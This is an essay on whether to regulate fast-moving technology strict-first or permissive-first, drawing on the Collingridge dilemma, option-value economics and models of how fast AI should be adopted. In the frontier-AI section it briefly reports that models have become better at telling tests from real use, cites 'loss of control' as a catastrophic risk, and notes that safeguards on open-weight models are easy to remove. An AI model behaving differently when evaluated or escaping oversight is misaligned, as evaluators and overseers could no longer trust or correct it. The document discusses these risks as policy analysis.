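# Overshoot Then Relax or Wait Then Tighten: The Order of Regulation for Fast-Moving Technology

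## Two orders of regulation and how to compare them

A government often has to decide how to regulate a new technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is. It can start with strict rules or permissive ones. In strict-first regulation, or "overshoot then relax", the law forbids or tightly restricts an activity by default, and regulators loosen the rules as evidence of safety arrives. American health authorities did this in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. In permissive-first regulation, or "wait then tighten", the law allows the activity by default, and legislators or regulators add restrictions as evidence of harm arrives. Most countries did this with social media, which companies ran for years before legislatures wrote rules aimed at it.

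Both orders have a second step. A strict-first government sets its opening rule tighter than it expects to need in the long run, and if nobody loosens the rule later, the result is a ban. A permissive-first government relies on being able to tighten in time, and if it can't, the result is almost no regulation. The choice between them therefore depends heavily on how likely the second step is and how late it will come.

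The labels apply to a particular activity in a particular place. A permitted technology is still subject to general rules on fraud, negligence and product safety, and a strict regime usually exempts a few uses that nobody worries about. A country can start with strict rules for an activity that its neighbour initially permits.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The classic account of why timing matters is *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by the British scholar David Collingridge. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his argument that to avoid a technology's harms, somebody must know that they exist or are coming, and it must be possible to change the technology to avoid them. These conditions seldom hold at the same time, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, the technology is easy to change,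 but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as the book puts it in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could still have changed its design and use easily, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later these problems were well known, but so many other things had developed around the car that changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

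An early rule is made in ignorance, so the dilemma is not quite the argument for acting early that people often take it to be. Collingridge thought good prediction was hopeless at that stage, but did not regard the dilemma as insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) notes. The remedy was to prefer "corrigible" decisions. If such a decision is a mistake, people can find that out quickly and cheaply, lose little in the meantime, and correct it at small expense. Genus and Stirling draw out the practical advice, which includes keeping several technical options open, favouring many small units over a few huge ones, and choosing low fixed costs where nobody can say what a correction would cost. Collingridge was writing about decisions on technology, but a first rule is also a decision and can be more or less corrigible.

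Croy reasonably objects that corrigibility costs money, and that how much of it to buy depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which nobody knows early on. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution, no one could have put a price on monitoring it either. Croy's own answer is that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was a new technology of a sort, but its effects were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

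History supports Croy here. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that new machines often do harm through old mechanisms, such as pollutants from combustion, so regulators know roughly what to look for. Industrial countries did clean up their cars, but only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. The article adds that control that lags and then catches up is good enough only where nature doesn't collapse suddenly or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

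A separate difficulty is that law moves slowly. Legal scholars call this the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Legislatures deadlock, and agencies and courts can take years over a single rule or case. As a result, some activities fall under rules written for an older technology or under no rules at all.

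The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma concern different delays. Even a parliament that could legislate overnight would face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would not know at first what to forbid. The pacing problem is the delay in changing the law that remains once this is known. Writers on AI mostly bring it up to explain missing restrictions, but a legislature that is slow to restrict a harmful product may well be slow to lift restrictions on a harmless one.

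### Restricting something safe, permitting something dangerous

A regulator who does not know how dangerous a technology is can make two mistakes, restricting something safe or permitting something dangerous. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) calls the first a "regulatory false positive". The second is a false negative.

Each order risks one of these mistakes first. If the technology is safe, strict-first regulation is wrong from the first day until someone relaxes it. If the technology is dangerous, permissive-first regulation is wrong until someone tightens it. The total loss from either mistake is roughly the yearly loss multiplied by the number of years until someone corrects it, plus whatever the correction cannot restore. A dangerous product that regulators catch within a year may therefore do less harm than holding back a useful medicine for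 twenty, or far more if some of the harm done in that year is permanent.

Banning a safe product is also a harder mistake to detect than allowing a dangerous one. A dangerous product on the market harms people, and someone may eventually count the victims. A ban on a safe product deprives people of something they have never had, and because hardly anyone is using it, little evidence accumulates that would justify lifting the ban.

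A rule can be too strict and too lax at once if it targets the wrong danger. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), recall that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the risk of exploding pressure vessels. A speed limit based on that worry would have restricted trains needlessly without addressing the explosions.

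### Harms that last and rules that last

Both harms and rules can be hard to correct. A death is irreversible, while a statute can be irreversible in practice because a legislature that is free to repeal it may never manage to. "Lock-in" describes a technology or law that has become hard to change even after people know it is wrong.

There is a good case for starting permissive when the harm is easy to repair and the rule is hard to repeal, and for starting strict when the harm is permanent and the rule is easy to lift. The choice is hard when both the harm and the rule would last.

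Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser call it a fallacy that governments must choose between bad early rules and dangerous inaction, because people can change regulations once they understand more. But they weaken this argument considerably by conceding that agreement on a rule is hard to reach, that institutions favour stability, and that rules are more likely to persist than to be reviewed.

Antitrust lawyers have disagreed over the same point. In the 1980s the American legal scholar Frank Easterbrook argued that courts should be slow to condemn business practices, because a mistaken precedent endures while competition erodes a monopoly that the courts wrongly spared. *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis* (Baker, 2015) lists this claim about durability among several erroneous assumptions that bias a neutral method towards leaving companies alone. Most of the case for either order of regulation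 depends on whether the bad rule or the harm lasts longer. That is a question of fact whose answer can differ from field to field, so it should not be assumed.

### Catastrophic harm and frontier AI

In this comparison, a harm is catastrophic if it is so large that no later rule, payment or repair could make up for it. Examples are mass deaths from an engineered disease and "loss of control", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Waiting for evidence is a poor plan if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself, but a better one if smaller accidents of the same kind come first.

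Frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, are an acute case of the problem Collingridge described, because they change fast and their makers understand them poorly. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, such systems could not reliably pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine; a little over three years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that leading systems did. New abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, in part because models have become better at telling tests from real use. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

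Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks then spread across borders and that the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. A government that banned such a model a year later could punish people in its own country for using it, but it could not recall the copies abroad.

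Collingridge saw nuclear power as the technology that showed the dilemma most strongly, yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civilian reactors among the well-managed risks. Engineers could build in several layers of safety, and the danger was confined to a small number of facilities with competent operators. The article finds control much harder for capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. A frontier model is concentrated in a few data centres under one company's control during training, but it can spread anywhere on the day the company publishes the weights.

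The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the policymaker's position an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Collingridge had a similar worry about technology becoming too entrenched to change, to which the evidence dilemma adds the risk of entrenching ineffective rules.

*AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension* (Shen) argues that rivalry between states makes both kinds of entrenchment worse. Governments competing for advantage define security risks to suit their strategy, and measures such as export controls then distort what regulators can learn from other countries' experience.

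### Five questions to ask of every case

Other technologies have been through this before, and their histories can test the arguments, provided one asks the same things of each. There is a precedent. For a large study of hazards that governments had been slow to act on, the editors of the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) put four broad questions to every case author. One was when the first credible scientific warning came, and another was what the responsible bodies then did or failed to do. Questions that begin from a warning suit permissive-first cases. In a strict-first case the news to look for is reassurance, so the questions need to work both ways:

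1. **What was the default?** Did the law forbid the activity or allow it when people still knew little about its effects?
2. **What new information arrived?** It may have come from an accident, a laboratory, or a country with a different rule. It also matters whether the default itself helped or hindered its arrival.
3. **Who had the power to change the rule?** An agency that can amend its own guidelines is in a different position from a legislature that must pass a new statute, or from a group of countries that must all agree.
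4. **How long did the change take?** The clock starts when the information became available and stops when the new rule took effect.
5. **What could no longer be undone by then?** Deaths and lasting pollution belong here, and so do industries that had grown up around a permitted product or research that a restriction had driven away.

### The cases are a selected sample

The historical record is a biased sample of what each order does, because it leaves out the catastrophes that strict rules prevented and the inventions they stopped. The episodes that remain are well known, most of them because of how they ended.

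The European Environment Agency's study shows how strong the effect can be. Every case in its first volume was a false negative, in which warnings existed and no one took preventive action. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, but no suitable ones emerged. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false positive and checked each against the scientific literature. They confirmed four as false positives: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf corn blight. In about a third of the 88 cases the risk was real, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Many of the rest were alarms on which no government had acted, or cases in which reducing one risk had raised another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are few compared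 with false negatives, and that fear of them is misplaced.

The count does not support that conclusion, because the 88 cases are accusations, most of them from a few sources. Four of the 88 accusations met the test, but precautionary rules as a whole could go wrong more or less often than that.

The test is also demanding, because it requires at least "high confidence", which starts at 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. A rule that is far too strict for a small but real risk therefore does not count as a mistake. Neither does a restriction that stopped the use that would have produced the evidence, since that case can stay "unsettled" for good. The study still refutes the claim that history is full of well-documented false alarms.

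The first volume has the same weakness in the opposite direction. Companies have sold many products without special permission and hurt nobody, but no one commissions case studies of those. A collection of disasters can show how a permissive start goes wrong and how long the repair takes, but not how often that happens.

Hindsight also distorts the comparison. A strict start that ended well looks wise even if the technology was harmless all along, and a regulator who made a reasonable bet and lost looks negligent. It is fairer to judge each choice by what people could have known at the time.

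The record of AI so far has the same gap. *Beyond the Binary* warns against mistaking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models for evidence of safety. The absence is evidence of safety, but very weak evidence, because a technology with a one per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year would get through its first ten years without one about nine times out of ten.

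## What irreversible harm and irreversible rules do to the value of waiting

Two economics papers from 1974 worked out how to make an irreversible decision when more information is coming. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, looked at whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

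Planners who spare an old forest this year can still clear it for a road next year, but they can't restore it once it has been cleared. If they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, sparing it has an extra advantage, because they will be able to act on what they learn. This advantage is the option value of preserving the forest. Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older idea with a similar name.

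Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Developing in period one settles the matter for both periods. Preserving in period one leaves the planner free to decide again at the start of period two, when the uncertainty has gone. Many analysts replace the uncertain future benefits with their average and decide everything today, which Fisher admits to having done too. This undervalues preservation by

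E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}] − max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}

where B₂(0) and B₂(1) are the uncertain second-period benefits without and with development, and E stands for the expected value. The first term is what the planner expects from choosing after the news, and the second is what the planner expects from choosing before it. The difference is never negative, and it does not depend on any dislike of risk.

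Suppose, with invented numbers, that a development yields 1 per period but has a 5 per cent chance of destroying something worth 15 per period. Its average gain is 0.25 per period, so a planner who works with averages builds at once and expects 0.5 over two periods. A planner who waits gets nothing in the first period, then builds only if the development proves harmless, which happens in 95 per cent of cases, for an expected gain of 0.95. Waiting is therefore better, even though building has a positive average gain in both periods. Henry proved that, in general, planners who work with averages make irreversible decisions too often.

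The option value is 0.70, the difference between 0.95 and the 0.25 that the planner would expect from deciding on period two in advance. Waiting also gives up 0.25 in period one, so the net gain is 0.45. Finance theorists usually mean the net figure by the value of an option to postpone an investment. Fisher treats the two concepts as equivalent, but *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates them. Under either definition, the value comes from being able to learn and then being free to act on what was learned.

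When a technology does permanent damage, a government can lift a restriction later but cannot undo the harm from having permitted the technology too early. This appears to favour strict-first regulation.

### Regulation has sunk costs too

The argument works equally well in the other direction if the rule is irreversible. A factory that installs pollution controls cannot get its money back if the pollutant turns out to be harmless. The OECD warns that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the benefits at stake. For a new technology, the irrecoverable losses from a strict start could include specialised compliance work, abandoned research and years in which patients went without a treatment.

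Option value belongs to whichever choice the government can reverse. Suppose the damage in the development example is 30 per period, and the government can now stop the activity after one period but can never lift a ban. Permitting the activity loses 0.5 on average in period one but gains 0.95 on average in period two, because the government lets it continue only if it is safe. Permitting therefore comes out 0.45 ahead of a permanent ban, even though the activity does more harm than good on average.

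Real policies often involve both kinds of irreversibility. Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, call the combined effect ambiguous. They model a government that can cut emissions only once, at a cost it can't recover. The damage from each unit of pollution fluctuates around a trend, and the government doesn't know whether that trend is rising or falling, but learns about it by watching the damage. The best policy is to act once the government is confident enough that the trend is rising, and the confidence it should require increases over time.

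Uncertainty can hasten or delay action in this model. Larger random fluctuations make it worth waiting longer on average. A steeper possible trend, up or down, makes the government act sooner on average, even though this also makes the future less certain. So uncertainty alone is not a reason for delay. The model assumes that the policy is permanent because governments seldom revise major environmental policies. A government that expected to revise its policy easily would have less reason to wait.

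### Does expecting to learn justify more caution now?

Arrow and Fisher's planner faces a yes-or-no choice about a piece of land, but many hazards build up with use, as carbon dioxide does in the atmosphere. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) study a product of this kind, whose harm depends on total consumption over two periods. They compare two societies that start with the same beliefs about the danger, only one of which expects scientists to learn more before the second period. They ask whether that society should consume less of the product today.

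A society that expects to learn more about a risk has a reason to consume more now. Better information will let it manage the problem more efficiently, so it can expect to be better off later. But it also has a reason to consume less, because the news may be terrible and a society that has held back will cope better. The balance depends on people's risk aversion, which is how much they dislike an uncertain outcome, and their prudence, which is how much extra they set aside when the future becomes riskier. In the cases that Gollier and colleagues can settle, the prospect of learning justifies more caution only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

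In the standard model, where people dislike a given percentage risk equally at every level of wealth, this condition requires relative risk aversion to be below 1. Estimates range from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the high historical returns on shares would take a value of about 30. If the higher estimates are right, expecting to learn is a reason to be less cautious today.

Gollier and colleagues then add irreversibility by assuming that society cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. In their simulations with relative risk aversion of 0.5, moving from no information to the most informative signal cuts the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if the stock is irreversible. With risk aversion of 1, information has no effect on early consumption until the irreversibility constraint binds, and then it lowers it. With risk aversion of 2, information raises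 early consumption if the stock is reversible, but can raise or lower it if the stock is irreversible.

A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, finds that irreversibility favours flexibility more widely than economists had recognised. The effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. In the standard model, this unwillingness is equivalent to high risk aversion, so the finding is consistent with the earlier paper's.

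Caution can still be right when prudence is low. The condition determines only whether the prospect of learning adds to the case for caution, and a large enough expected harm justifies a restriction either way. The model also assumes learning by waiting, in which information about dangers arrives over time at the same rate however much people use the product. But much of what people know about a technology comes from learning by doing, which means building it, deploying it or scaling it up.

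### A two-period example

A simple illustrative model can combine the harm, the rules and the source of information. Its numbers do not describe any real technology.

Suppose a technology yields a benefit B in each of two periods. With probability p it is dangerous and also causes expected harm D per period, where D is larger than B. Everyone learns whether it is dangerous after the first period. A strict rule prevents both the benefit and the harm. Regulators loosen a strict rule with probability r if the technology proves safe, and tighten a permissive rule with probability t if it proves dangerous.

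Under strict-first regulation, society gains only if the technology is safe and regulators loosen the rule, which is worth (1 − p)rB on average. Under permissive-first regulation, a safe technology yields 2B. A dangerous one loses D − B in period one and again in period two unless regulators tighten the rule, so the expected loss is (2 − t)(D − B). The average value of a permissive start is therefore 2(1 − p)B − p(2 − t)(D − B). Strict-first is better when

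p(2 − t)(D − B) > (1 − p)(2 − r)B

The left side is the expected loss from permitting a dangerous technology, and the right side is the expected loss from restricting a safe one. On average, a dangerous technology stays legal for 2 − t periods and a safe one stays restricted for 2 − r periods.

The table gives the break-even value of D when B = 1 and p = 0.05. Strict-first is better when D is above that value. The last column is for the case where a strict rule reveals the truth only half the time, because hardly anyone is using the technology, and where regulators who learn nothing leave the rule in place. This replaces r with 0.5r.

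| How easily regulators change the rules | r | t | Break-even D | Break-even D if a strict rule reveals the truth half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They always correct either rule | 1 | 1 | 20 | about 30 |
| They loosen more readily than they tighten | 0.8 | 0.5 | about 16 | about 21 |
| They tighten more readily than they loosen | 0.3 | 0.9 | about 30 | about 33 |
| They can loosen but never tighten | 1 | 0 | about 11 | about 15 |
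| They can tighten but never loosen | 0 | 1 | 39 | 39 |

When regulators always correct either rule, the break-even point is where the expected harm, pD, equals the benefit. Period two doesn't affect the choice, because both orders lead to the same place by then. The break-even point is the same whenever r and t are equal, even if both are low. Slow government therefore favours neither order unless it is slower to correct one rule than the other.

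Arrow and Fisher's forest is the case in which regulators can loosen rules but never tighten them. Compared with a case where they can always do both, a technology then needs to be only about half as dangerous to justify starting with a strict rule. If regulators can tighten but never loosen, it needs to be almost twice as dangerous.

Information matters about as much as the rules do. With r = 0.8 and t = 0.5, strict-first has an advantage over the baseline of 20 if the truth becomes known even under a strict rule, but loses it if the truth stays hidden under that rule half the time. A permissive rule can also fail to reveal a danger, as when a disease takes decades to appear. Halving t in the same case, from 0.5 to 0.25, lowers the break-even D from about 16 to 14.

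Using two periods of equal length understates the effect of a lasting mistake. Suppose regulators get one chance to change the rule after period one, and the result then stands for ten periods. The break-even D falls to about 11 with r = 0.8 and t = 0.5, and rises to 77 with r = 0.3 and t = 0.9. Where political interests and legal procedure make a first rule last for decades, r and t can matter more than the first period's harms and benefits.

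The model leaves out partial restrictions, such as a regulator allowing only trials or small deployments. Formal models of AI pacing treat the choice as one of speed. The model can represent permanent harm only if D includes the damage from all later years. It represents a single irreparable catastrophe poorly, since tightening afterwards would achieve little.

### The option to wait before passing AI bills

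*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, uses option theory to argue against hurried AI laws. In finance, a "real option" is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Rinehart argues that regulators have a similar option because they can use their authority now or hold it back until they know more, and that the value of holding it back should count against any new rule.

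The argument depends on the right side of the inequality, the loss from restricting something safe. It requires r to be low, because passing a bill that legislators could easily repeal would give up little option value. Rinehart warns that premature laws may be bad but doesn't show that they would be hard to remove, which the finance analogy requires.

The case for waiting also needs t to be high, since an option is worth little to someone who won't exercise it in time. Rinehart answers that the United States already has over 500 federal rules, standards and similar documents that bear on AI, as well as consumer protection law, product recalls and court cases. These could reduce the harm in period one and speed up the correction. But Rinehart begins from the pacing problem, which is some evidence that t is low wherever existing powers fall short, as product recalls do with published model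 weights.

On existential risks, Rinehart says that "detection is more important than prevention". That is right only if the warning comes early enough to act on. Rinehart concedes that such risks call for federal action, and objects mainly to rushed state laws.

### Precaution against catastrophe

The usual legal argument for acting early is the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, contains a weak version: a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. The strong Wingspread version, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, calls for precautions against threats of harm in general and does not require the precautions to be cost-effective.

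The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects strong versions of the principle because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids everything and gives no direction. Sunstein nevertheless defends narrower principles. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Sunstein thus applies the same theory as Rinehart, but to preserve the ability to prevent the harm rather than the freedom to regulate.

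*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for extra precautions against the worst outcomes, all concerning the left side of the inequality. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, so they underestimate p times D. Politicians delay when the costs of a precaution are immediate and the benefits come much later, which lowers t. And regulators may be unable to put a probability on the catastrophe at all.

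Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to act against the risk of human extinction from AI, under the precautionary principle and the right to life. Such a duty would rule out doing nothing but leave open how strict the first rule should be, since a state could begin with mandatory testing or with a ban.

### When p and D are unknown

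Regulators may still be able to decide with only a rough idea of p. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of a catastrophic risk whose probability is known only to be between 1 and 10 per cent. If regulators always correct either rule, the break-even D is between 10 and 100 times B. Whatever the exact probability within that range, a harm above 100B justifies a strict start and a harm below 10B does not, so a better estimate of p matters only when the harm falls between the two.

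The harder case is Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. One response is the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, applies the rule to AI and concludes that meaningful regulation now is better than waiting.

In the two-period example, maximin favours a strict start whatever the value of p, because the worst result of a strict rule is zero and the worst result of a permissive rule is a loss. A one-in-a-million chance of a harm slightly larger than the benefit would be enough to restrict the technology. Tokson avoids this by limiting maximin to "nontrivial" risks of catastrophe, but calling a risk nontrivial requires a rough judgment about p. The result also depends on assuming that the worst outcome of a strict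 rule is zero. If the technology would have prevented a pandemic, restricting it could be catastrophic too, and maximin would no longer clearly favour either rule.

Much of the argument over AI is therefore about whether anyone can estimate p. *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter that Tokson criticises, holds that human extinction by AI is too unlike any past event for history to guide a forecast. Tokson replies that one can break the risk into parts that do have precedents, such as machines outperforming people at particular tasks, systems pursuing the wrong goals, and species dying out after a more capable one arrives. One then multiplies the estimates for each part. This is better than refusing to estimate, but each precedent is a loose analogy, and multiplying the estimates compounds their errors.

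Tokson also cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. If that figure is even roughly right, the inequality clearly favours a strict start, because extinction is far more than ten times as bad as losing a period's benefits. It would still favour one if the experts' estimate were ten times too high. A sceptic who favours a permissive start must argue that the true probability is several orders of magnitude smaller, that the early period adds very little of the risk, or that a strict rule would not reduce it.

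## Models of how fast to let a dangerous technology grow

Regulators can cap a technology's scale and raise the cap over time, rather than only permit or restrict the technology as in the two-period example. Economists have recently modelled how fast to do this for AI, and their advice ranges from decades of delay to immediate adoption. Much of the disagreement comes from the models' different assumptions about how people find out about the danger.

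Holding back a dangerous technology gives up some of its benefits. If regulators learn about its risks from its use, rather than just by waiting, holding it back also delays the evidence that would justify releasing it.

### Slow adoption while society learns

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume learning by waiting. In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how advanced the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, however many sectors have adopted it.

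A sector should switch when

gain today > μ × λ × η × (loss if stuck)

where μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the rate at which a disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. As μ falls, more sectors pass the test, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

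In the paper's numerical example, the new technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using it would be stuck. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, the formula implies that no sector should adopt it for about the first 18 years and that full adoption should take about 40. If it improves by 3.8 per cent, adoption should start sooner, after about nine years, but take almost 60 to reach the most vulnerable sectors. Adoption starts late in both cases partly because the two technologies start out equally good.

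The result that a better technology should spread more slowly is counterintuitive. It holds partly because the technology's potential damage grows with its abilities, and partly because, when benefits will keep growing rapidly, a few years' delay sacrifices little compared with the benefits still to come. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

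This amounts to strict-first regulation, relaxed one sector at a time. Unregulated firms that bore only part of the damage would adopt the technology too early, and perhaps in the wrong order, since the most harmful uses may also be profitable. A uniform tax would slow adoption in every sector but couldn't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can do better than no regulation by letting low-damage sectors adopt freely and barring the others until a set date.

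Their case for delay depends heavily on the assumption that people can learn about a technology's dangers by waiting. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they also list learning from early use as a topic for later work.

### Harms that only use reveals

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first of two periods equals the rate of adoption. Full adoption would therefore always reveal whether AI is harmful, while no adoption would reveal nothing.

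Suppose, in the two-period example with t = 1 and r = 0, that a harmful AI does ten times as much damage as it brings benefits, and that both periods count equally. A planner who couldn't learn would adopt it only if the chance of harm was below 10 per cent. If the planner learns from use and can withdraw the technology afterwards, adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 18 per cent. Above 10 per cent, the planner expects a loss in the first period but accepts it to find out whether the technology is worth keeping. Nothing happens under a strict rule that could change regulators' minds, so they never loosen it, although they always correct a permissive one.

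The advice changes if adoption is irreversible. With the same numbers, full early adoption is best only when the chance of harm is below about 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, where a planner who couldn't learn would be indifferent, the best choice is to adopt halfway. That gives a good chance of discovering the harm while some adoption can still be prevented.

Gans also models "lab learning", in which tests reveal harm without any adoption. The table shows how being able to learn changes how much a planner should adopt in the first period, compared with a planner who can't learn at all. An optimist expects the benefits to exceed the harm on average, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

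| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less; pessimists may adopt more |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt less; pessimists don't change |

A regulator who can find a technology's dangers in a laboratory has no reason to test it on the public, but Gans points out that laboratory tests work poorly when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once millions of people use it.

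The argument for early adoption is good when the harms are those Gans mainly has in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, because a society can suffer some of these, notice, and change course. The argument is much weaker for a catastrophe that nobody can undo.

### Test first, then release or withdraw

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, look for a middle way. In their model, a company has a new algorithm that may harm people who don't use it, and can release it to everyone or test it on a limited group first. A larger test is more likely to produce information, but the first users increase that likelihood the most.

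If the expected harm to society is small enough relative to the benefits, the regulator lets the company release the algorithm immediately. Otherwise the company must begin with a "sandbox", a trial with a capped number of users. Once the results are known, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the company to withdraw the algorithm. In the model, this two-stage policy produces the best possible outcome for society.

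Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes, economists' usual remedy for harm that falls on others, fail here because developers are more optimistic than regulators. The threat of a bill for damages won't deter a developer who believes the algorithm is harmless and so never expects to receive one. The regulator could charge in advance, but the right charge depends on how optimistic the developer is, and developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less. A cap on the number of users works without anyone knowing what the developer believes. Limited liability strengthens the case for acting beforehand, since a bankrupt company can't pay for a very large harm.

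Regulators already use sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. Companies sometimes restrict themselves too. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026.

In this model, a complete ban is never the best way to begin, even for a very risky algorithm. This follows from the assumptions that the first few users produce a lot of information and that harm is proportional to the number of users. The second assumption is reasonable for fraud or political polarisation, but not for an algorithm that could help somebody make a biological weapon, where one user in the trial might be enough to cause the harm.

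The sandbox also depends on the assumption that an algorithm stops doing harm once the regulator orders it off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues briefly consider releases that can't be undone. The two stages then become one, and the regulator allows every algorithm with a positive expected value and forbids the rest. This choice is starker than in Gans's irreversible case, where a partial release still informs the decision about whether to release the technology to everyone else.

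### A speed limit that moves

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that controls the level of a technology, which could represent how widely the firm has deployed it or how far it has developed it. The firm and the regulator learn more about the danger both as the level rises and as time passes at a fixed level. Scale and time can also interact. For example, a side effect might become visible only after the technology has been in wide use for several years.

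The firm may know more about the danger than the regulator. It also wants to take more risk than society does, either because it bears only part of the harm or because it would gain disproportionately from success. The technology's level can only rise or stay where it is.

Regulators could respond with taxes, fixed caps or more complicated schedules of payments. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap for each date that moves as information arrives. It works as follows:

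1. The regulator works out how it would develop the technology if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The plan covers how far to go now and how to respond to each possible piece of news.
2. The level in that plan becomes the firm's cap for the current date.
3. Below the cap the firm pays nothing and may go as slowly as it likes. Above the cap the penalty is prohibitive.
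4. As time passes and the technology grows, the regulator sees what has come to light and raises the cap or leaves it alone.

The first theorem is that the adaptive speed limit gives society the best worst-case result. The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly how much risk the firm wants to take, so the worst case for each rule is the kind of firm that leaves society worst off under it.

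If the firm has no private knowledge, the regulator can do no better than run the technology itself, and a cap achieves the same result if the firm goes right up to it. A firm that knows more may stay below the cap because it has had bad news or wants to keep the level low in case bad news comes. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any danger great enough to make it hold back is also great enough for society to benefit from its restraint. Private knowledge can therefore only improve on the result the regulator would have achieved alone.

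The second theorem is about whether the government would still want the rule later. Many policies look good when announced but become unattractive once companies have responded. With the adaptive speed limit, at every later date and whatever the firm has done, no alternative rule would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. When the technology has a finite number of levels, it is the only rule with this property that also gives the best worst-case guarantee. Other rules can match the guarantee by keeping the same cap while rewarding firms for approaching it, but a government would later want to drop the rewards, because without them a firm with bad news is more likely to stop early.

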